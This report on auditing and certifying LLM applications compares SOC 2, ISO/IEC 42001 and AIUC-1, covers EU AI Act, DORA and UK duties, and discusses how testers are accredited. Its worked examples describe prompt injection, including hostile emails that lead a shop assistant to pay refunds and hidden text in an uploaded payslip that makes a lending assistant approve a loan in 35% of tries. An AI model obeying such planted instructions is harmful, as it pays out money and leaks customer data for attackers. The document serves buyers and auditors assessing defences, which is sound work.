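Vendors often answer questions about AI security by citing SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001, which are better known than audits of LLM applications. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 2 report covers how those controls worked over a period of months. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments.

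A hypothetical retailer could legitimately hold both a SOC 2 report and an ISO certificate while its assistant paid refunds to strangers, because neither audit necessarily tests how the assistant responds to a hostile email. The SOC 2 auditor might confirm that the retailer promptly removes former employees' accounts and reviews changes to its code. The ISO auditor might confirm that someone is responsible for the assistant and has assessed its risks.

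| Document | What it covers | How long it lasts | Does someone attack the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | A company's general controls | Describes a past period | Not as part of the opinion |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A company's management of AI | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits | No |
| AIUC-1 certificate | One AI agent and the controls around it | 12 months, with tests at least every three months | Yes, mostly with automated attacks |
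| Penetration test report | The systems named in its scope | Describes the dates of testing | Yes |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit, which covers documents and design first and then how the system works in practice. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers' competence (ISO, 2025). An ISO 42001 certificate can therefore be good evidence that a company will deal sensibly with a newly discovered weakness, but it isn't evidence that the assistant has no weaknesses.

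A buyer should also confirm that the audit took place. The start-up Delve sells software that automates preparation for SOC 2 and similar audits. In March 2026, the anonymous post *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) accused the company of fabricating compliance evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without checking. Delve disputes the accusations and attributes similarities between reports to standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Several clients, including the software company Lovable, said they were moving to competitors. The accusations don't prove that any particular report was worthless, but IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies relying on a flawed certificate may be liable themselves. A buyer can look up the audit firm independently and ask it to confirm the report's date and scope.

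### AIUC-1 and who does which part

AIUC-1 is a certification specifically for AI agents. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in July 2025 to combine a standard, audits and insurance (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

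Published accounts disagree about who tests the agent. Mindgard, which sells AI security tests, says in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that the accredited auditor does. But Schellman (2026), the first authorised auditor, announced that AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects evidence and writes the report. In a mid-2026 podcast interview, Security & GRC Decoded's *The Trust Gap in AI*, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani confirmed that his company ran the tests itself. He said AIUC was working on letting others run them but had found it hard to verify that someone else had tested properly.

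| Part of the process | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard and updating it every quarter | AIUC, with advice from more than 250 security leaders and other experts |
| Choosing the agent and the auditor | The vendor |
| Finding and closing gaps before the tests | The vendor with help from AIUC |
| Attacking the agent | AIUC |
| Reviewing policies, code, configuration and logs | The auditor |
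| Accrediting auditors and checking their work | AIUC |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC, after receiving the auditor's report |
| Insuring the certified agent | Insurers at Lloyd's of London, who pay AIUC a fee |

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes AIUC's team helping the vendor fix problems and then running the tests. Schellman says that it acts only as an assessor and never as an adviser. That separation is meaningful for Schellman's share of the work, but AIUC both advises and tests on the technical part. AIUC may be reluctant to report that an agent it helped prepare performs badly.

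The value of an auditor's accreditation also depends on who granted it and for which standard. AIUC accredits AIUC-1 auditors itself, whereas recognised accreditation bodies oversee certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. Coalfire (2026) announced provisional AIUC-1 accreditation in May. Sensiba, another provisional auditor, says this status means AIUC has started but not finished observing an audit. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises accreditation from three national bodies, but that accreditation is for ISO/IEC 42001. For AIUC-1, BSI offers only the audit of operational controls.

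Certification takes about eight weeks once the vendor is ready, although preparation often takes six months. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports that certifying a company that makes voice agents involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. The vendor then receives a report of about 100 pages that includes the test results. A buyer should ask for this report, since the certificate contains little information about how the agent performed.

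### What the thousands of tests can show

AIUC's David Meyer described the tests in the same podcast. His team lists scenarios that combine a risk, such as leaking data, with a type of attack, such as a particular encoding. It then decides how many prompts of each kind would represent what the agent will encounter in use, runs them and grades the replies. The auditor's review of code and configuration helps show whether the vendor has installed suitable safeguards.

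This is more than either SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 requires. It is also probably a good way to estimate how often ordinary mistakes happen, because next month's customers will resemble last month's. But attackers don't behave like a representative sample of customers, and even when the average failure rate is low, a particular attack email can still succeed 35% of the time.

Buyers can also mistake the 5,000 scenarios for 5,000 different techniques, but Mindgard points out that many are variants of the same attack. If AIUC divided them equally among its six domains, security would get about 830, and the tests that reach the agent through email or documents might be only a fraction of those. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* adds that AI helps to run and analyse the tests, and people make the final check. Buyers should ask how many scenarios used the entry points of their own installation, and whether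 anyone tried to attack the agent by hand.

Vendors can claim more in their marketing than a certificate shows. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced that certification "validates" that its agents operate safely. The tests could show only that the agents resisted most or all of the attacks AIUC tried. Fieldguide was also launching support for AIUC-1 audits, so it sells tools to auditors of the scheme that certified it. That doesn't invalidate its certificate, but buyers should know about it.

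### Does insurance keep the certifier honest?

Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, makes three criticisms in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Vendors have a lot of control over the scope because the standard doesn't define "AI agent". They also choose the auditor, which encourages audit firms to compete on speed and ease. His most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated.

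AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. Dattani also argues that AIUC has a strong incentive to keep the standard high because its revenue depends on pricing the policies well. The argument is somewhat persuasive, since an insurer that received many claims would stop trusting the certificate.

How much insurance adds to an audit's credibility depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard writes that AIUC is not a licensed insurer and that a partner such as Beazley would pay, while AIUC earns a commission that may depend partly on losses. This fits Dattani's own description of insurers paying AIUC a fee. If so, AIUC bears losses only indirectly.

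A certifier has a stronger financial reason to refuse a weak product if it must pay insurance claims itself than if a claim costs it only its commission. In a hypothetical case, a certifier charges 40,000 euros for a certificate, expects 3,000 euros in insurance commission, and suspects that the product has a 10% chance of causing a claim of one million euros. If the certifier had to pay the claim, its expected loss of 100,000 euros would exceed its income of 43,000 euros, and it should refuse the certificate. If it would lose only the commission, its expected loss would be 300 euros, and the certificate would be profitable. The risk to its reputation could still lead it to refuse, but reputation was also supposed to restrain the rating agencies.

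The insurer itself has a stronger incentive to judge the risk accurately, so a buyer can treat its terms as evidence. An insurer that offers high cover at a low price after reading the test results stands to lose money if it has misjudged the risk. But its policy may exclude some attacks, and its incentive extends only to losses it has to pay. A leak of customers' addresses can do lasting harm that no policy covers. LawAI's mandatory insurance would have the same problem unless the law made developers liable for such harm.

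Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that the AICPA, the accountants' body, had joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. If the AICPA takes over some of the oversight of AIUC-1, that would weaken Zeltser's objection that the scheme rests on AIUC's own authority, but it would not by itself change who pays the auditor. AIUC also helps fund AVERI, and so supports research on the independence of AI audits.

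Despite his criticisms, Zeltser advises buyers to treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents. That seems right. For the invented shop assistant, an AIUC-1 report would be better evidence about prompt injection than a SOC 2 report, but weaker evidence than a full audit in which experts also read the refund code and tried to forge emails.

### How long a result stays current

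AIUC-1 deals with changes better than a yearly test does. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter and adds the latest results to the report, while the auditor reviews the controls once a year. But a vendor could replace the model the day after a quarterly test, leaving customers with an untested version for up to three months. Mindgard found no published rule for what happens when an agent fails a quarterly test. A buyer who writes the certificate into a contract should specify whether the vendor must report a failure and how soon.

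Public registers can help buyers check certificate dates. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) shows an AIUC-1 entry for a sales coaching product, created or renewed on 21 July 2025. A 12-month certificate from that date would have expired in July 2026. The vendor may well have renewed it without updating the entry, but a buyer who reads the entry after that should ask for the current certificate and the latest quarterly results.

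Testing on fixed dates is a poor substitute for testing after important changes. The buyer can ask the vendor to repeat the saved attacks whenever the vendor changes the model, the system prompt or the agent's tools. Even the full run from the invented audit fits into one night. A new tool also needs new attacks. If the retailer lets its assistant change delivery addresses, none of the old attacks will test that function.

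### Questions for the buyer

A buyer who has time for only one request should ask to read the full report. These questions help with the rest:

1. Which product, version, tools and data did the auditor test, and what did the scope exclude?
2. Did the attacks arrive through every channel that we will use, and did people also attack by hand?
3. How many different attack cases did the auditor try, how many worked at least once, and who checked the software's verdicts?
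4. Who chose and paid the auditor, and what else does the auditor sell to you?
5. Could you edit or withhold the report, and have you commissioned other audits that we haven't seen?
6. Which findings are still open, and which fixes depend only on the prompt?
7. What has changed since the last test, and will you tell us about the next change before we use it?

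## What regulators require and accept

The developer of an ordinary LLM application has no general legal duty in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States to hire an outside security tester. The clearest exception is EU financial law, which requires large banks to commission test attacks on their live systems. The EU's AI Act also requires outside assessment of some products and biometric systems, although the assessor may do no more than read the developer's own test results. For almost all other developers, an audit is voluntary, and the report serves as evidence that they took a broader legal duty seriously.

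### The security duty in the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their use. Its high-risk category covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometrics, and AI in certain products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that the provider of an ordinary chatbot has a much lighter duty, to make sure users know they are dealing with AI.

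The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. They must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the defences must include measures against poisoned training data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause model errors, and attacks on confidentiality.

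The article doesn't name prompt injection, but the duty very likely covers hidden text in an email, since that is an input designed to make the model err. It is less clear whether a logged-in customer who attacks through the chat window is an unauthorised third party, because the customer is allowed to use the chat but not to obtain other people's data through it. Until a court decides, a careful provider will test for both kinds of attack.

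Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't mention penetration tests or outside testers. Article 9 is closer to the statistics of an audit, because it requires providers to test before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they set in advance. For example, a provider could require zero successes in 300 attempts for each of its most dangerous attack cases, which is the number of attempts needed to put a 1% upper bound on the success rate. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity the provider tested but doesn't specify a unit, so one provider might give a success rate and another a list of controls.

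*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. Article 55 doesn't apply to a retailer that rents such a model.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment. For most uses in Annex III, Article 43 prescribes self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps, in which the provider verifies its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements and checks its design and development process. No outside party takes part, though the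 authorities can ask for the documents later.

An outside assessor under the AI Act is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for this work. The table combines the text in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the July amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as credit scoring and recruitment | The provider |
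| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometrics | A notified body |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, which may be the manufacturer |

A product does not need an outside assessment just because it contains AI. If the product's own law lets a manufacturer assess itself by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so, provided it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements.

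Notified bodies begin with the provider's quality system and documentation, and they don't necessarily attack the system either. Under Annex VII they can ask for further tests, and they must run adequate tests themselves if the provider's tests don't satisfy them. A thorough voluntary audit report might therefore spare the provider another round of testing, which is one of the few ways such a report could directly affect an official procedure.

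The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses without a new law. Under Article 43, it must consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity. The EU has just postponed the whole regime, partly because national authorities were late, so capacity could be the harder condition to meet.

### The new dates

The high-risk duties were originally to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the July amendment, they were delayed because standards and guidance were missing and the authorities were set up late.

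| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Users must learn that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for the products in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates don't depend on when the standards appear, and advises companies not to count on another extension.

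High-risk systems put into service before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk duties until the company significantly changes their design, unless they are intended for public authorities. A lender that launches a credit assistant in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet Article 15. For an LLM application, replacing the underlying model probably counts as a significant change and correcting a sentence in the prompt probably doesn't, but the regulation doesn't settle either case.

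### The missing cybersecurity standard

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the requirements it covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary (the "presumption of conformity").

The Commission announced the AI Act's first harmonised standard, EN 18286, on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard supports the duty in Article 17 to have a quality management system, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. It doesn't cover cybersecurity.

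The standard that matters for security testing, prEN 18282, is still a draft. The European standards bodies sent it to their members for comment in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 15 July as the end of the public enquiry in Germany. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft covers the attacks named in Article 15 and is meant to provide objective criteria for judging technical measures against them. If the final version keeps these criteria, auditors will have something firmer than "appropriate" to test against. Outsiders may find it hard to follow how the standard is developed, and Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho calls for more openness in this process in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November.

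Because the standard is missing, a provider taking a biometric system through the procedure today would need a notified body. Such a provider can choose self-assessment only if it has applied standards or specifications for requirements such as Article 15. The missing standard doesn't change who assesses credit-scoring systems, but their providers have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" means.

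Some providers may also be able to show compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for hardware and software products. If that law covers a high-risk AI system, and both the system and the maker's processes meet its essential requirements, the amended AI Act treats the system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the maker's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. This will help companies that sell installable software more than those that only run a website, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes most pure online services.

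### Attacks on live banks under DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment firms and the other financial companies it lists in the EU. All but the smallest must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The testers must be independent, but they can be employees.

Supervisors also select firms, mostly large ones, for threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. The procedure differs a great deal from the invented 20-day audit:

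1. An outside intelligence provider studies which attackers might target the firm and how they work.
2. Testers turn this into scenarios and attack the live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team at the firm knows about the test.
3. Testers and defenders then go through the attacks together.
4. The firm sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs. The authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules.

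Banks that the European Central Bank classes as significant must always use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff under certain conditions, but they must use external testers for every third test.

DORA doesn't mention language models. An LLM application becomes part of a threat-led penetration test if it supports a critical or important function and the scenarios lead the testers to it. This can include an assistant that the bank rents, because contracts with suppliers that support such functions must require them to cooperate with the test. But if the threat intelligence suggests that attackers would use stolen passwords, the bank could complete the test without anyone sending its assistant a malicious document.

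A threat-led test on a bank's live systems can reveal whether staff notice an intruder, which a test on a copy can't. It is a poor way to measure how often a prompt injection works, because testers can't safely repeat a damaging attack 40 times on live systems. The attestation confirms that the test procedure was sound, so a customer shouldn't read it as a security certificate.

### The British code and its European offspring

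The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code is voluntary and marks its requirements with "shall" and its recommendations with "should". It requires developers to test their systems before release and recommends that they use independent security testers with skills relevant to AI. A company can therefore meet every requirement without hiring an outside firm.

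The code soon became the basis for international standards. In April 2025, ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, issued a technical specification with 13 principles and 72 more detailed "trackable" provisions, covering five phases of a system's life (ETSI, 2025). In December it published a full European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to the British code and to earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies.

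A "European standard" of this kind gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, despite its title, because the Commission has not cited it for that purpose. An auditor can still use it by recording the evidence for each provision that applies to the product, which makes reports easier to compare. Evidence for the testing provision should include the attack cases and results.

The UK is also trying to improve the auditors. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, begins with a consortium of interested organisations that is to work towards a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills auditors need, and terms for their access to information. An £11 million fund is to support new assurance methods. The government left formal certification of auditors for later, which is reasonable while there is so little agreement on what a competent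 AI audit contains. For now, British buyers have to judge auditors by their methods and past reports.

### NIST guidance and the Illinois law

NIST publishes voluntary guidance for companies but doesn't certify their applications. Its AI Risk Management Framework recommends that regular assessments involve either independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. A companion document from July 2024, the Generative AI Profile, covers prompt injection and recommends adversarial testing. A customer can make any of these recommendations binding by writing them into a contract, and a company accused of carelessness can point to the guidance it followed.

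Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits from 2028, but only of large frontier developers, the companies behind the most capable models. The requirement does not cover a retailer that rents one of those models. The retailer may learn something about its supplier's safety practices from the supplier's audit, but the auditor would have no reason to look at the retailer's prompts, order lookup or refund function.

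### Who checks the testers

In most countries a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK or DAkkS in Germany, periodically assesses laboratories and certifiers against an international standard. The accreditation has a scope, a public list of the activities it covers, so a laboratory accredited to test firewalls can't claim to be accredited for testing chatbots.

| Standard | Who can get accreditation | What it reveals about technical skill |
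|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Most: the assessors examine staff competence, test methods and the validity of results |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Some: the certifier must have competent staff and suitable tests, but may use another laboratory |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 | Little about attacks: it concerns the ability to audit how an organisation manages AI |

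Only ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation directly assesses whether a laboratory can carry out a particular technical test. The laboratory has to show that its method works, account for uncertainty in its results and compare its performance with that of other laboratories. These requirements would suit the automated part of an audit well. An accreditation body could give five laboratories the same deliberately vulnerable assistant and the same attack cases, then compare the attack success rates they report to identify, for example, a laboratory whose judge missed 40% of successful attacks.

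The standard suits expert testing less well. Assessors can check that a laboratory's testers follow its documented method for exploring an application, but it is much harder to check whether those testers would think to forge a customer's email address and ask for the refund as a voucher. A buyer who cares about this has to look at who the testers are and what they have found before.

ISO/IEC 17065 is valuable mainly for its rules on impartiality. The person who decides on a certificate can't have evaluated the product, and the certifier may not advise the client on that product. Under AIUC-1, one company helps vendors prepare, tests their agents and issues the certificates, so these tasks would have to be divided differently to meet such rules.

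Notified bodies under the AI Act also have a defined scope. Under the July amendment, a body must apply for codes that describe both the use and the technology, and a provider can check that its notified body holds the right ones. Three codes cover biometrics, and another covers generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models. Agentic AI falls under a code for emerging technologies. Bodies already approved under the product laws have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

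### The support assistant becomes a lender

Annex III doesn't list customer support or refunds, so Article 15 doesn't apply to the invented support assistant. The retailer must tell customers that they are talking to an AI. Because the assistant handles addresses and orders, the retailer also has to comply with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which requires companies to test their security measures regularly. The GDPR doesn't require an outside tester, but the audit report would be good evidence of that testing. The report could also count against the retailer if a customer's address leaks six months after the auditor rated that weakness high, because the retailer couldn't claim that it didn't know about the weakness.

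Now suppose the retailer starts selling furniture on credit. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page places an assistant that only explains the application form outside the high-risk category, even if it tells applicants how an answer might affect their chances. Once the assistant calculates a score or decides on applications, it assesses people's creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use. This holds even if an employee signs off each decision, because the category includes scores intended to support a human decision.

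The examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines are helpful but not law. The Commission published the guidelines on 19 May, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The Commission acknowledges in *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

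| | Support and refunds | Credit decisions for the retailer | Credit decisions for a large bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Doesn't apply | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Assessment under the AI Act | None | By the provider itself | By the provider itself |
| DORA | Doesn't apply | Usually doesn't apply to a shop that lends its own money | Yearly tests if the function is critical or important; threat-led tests if the supervisor selects the bank |
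| Outside security tester required | No | No | Only for the threat-led test |

The dates in the table assume a new system or one whose design changes significantly after December 2027. In the middle column, the retailer would have to run a risk management system, keep logs, arrange human oversight, document the assistant and declare that it meets the requirements. The technical documentation listed in the Act includes test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The audit report would belong in this documentation, and a supervisor could ask to see it.

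The old report would not be much use for this, because the auditor never tested credit applications. Applicants now upload payslips, and an applicant could hide an instruction in the file telling the assistant to approve the loan. In the old audit, an attack counted as successful only if the refund appeared in the payment record. For a loan, the auditor must also show that the assistant would not have approved it without the hidden instruction.

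The invented auditor therefore creates an applicant who should be refused and submits the application 40 times with a clean payslip and 40 times with the hidden text. The assistant approves two of the clean applications (5%) and 14 of the manipulated ones (35%). The two clean approvals are errors that happen without an attacker, so they concern accuracy. The increase to 35% is very unlikely to be chance and is evidence of a security weakness. Article 15 covers both problems, but their remedies differ, and a report that gave only the 35% figure would leave out the accuracy problem.

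Even a much better result would prove compliance with only a small part of what the Act requires. It would show that particular attacks on a particular version failed, and perhaps that a check in the code would stop others, but not that the assistant treats applicants fairly, that its data are suitable, or that the employee who reviews its decisions ever disagrees with it. If the retailer later makes a substantial modification to the assistant, it must repeat the conformity assessment.

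An online lender could also license the retailer's assistant for customer support and then let it decide loan applications, which would legally make the lender the provider. Under the July amendment, the retailer must then tell the lender about known limitations and failures and give it targeted access for testing. The retailer can avoid these duties by clearly specifying beforehand that nobody may turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A retailer that licenses its assistant widely should probably put that restriction in the contract now.

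Providers of high-risk systems must also have a written agreement with the companies that supply their models, covering the information and technical access the providers need to comply. The agreement could also authorise auditors to run attacks that the model supplier's standard terms might prohibit, which would solve part of the auditors' problem with permission.

The retailer could fix the payslip weakness by having ordinary code, rather than the model, make the lending decision. The code would get the applicant's income from a verified source and apply fixed lending rules, while the assistant would only collect the documents and explain the outcome. Hidden text in a payslip could still make the explanation false, but it could no longer get a loan approved. Judging by the Commission's examples, the assistant would probably no longer be high-risk, although the retailer would have to classify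 the decision software separately if it also used AI.
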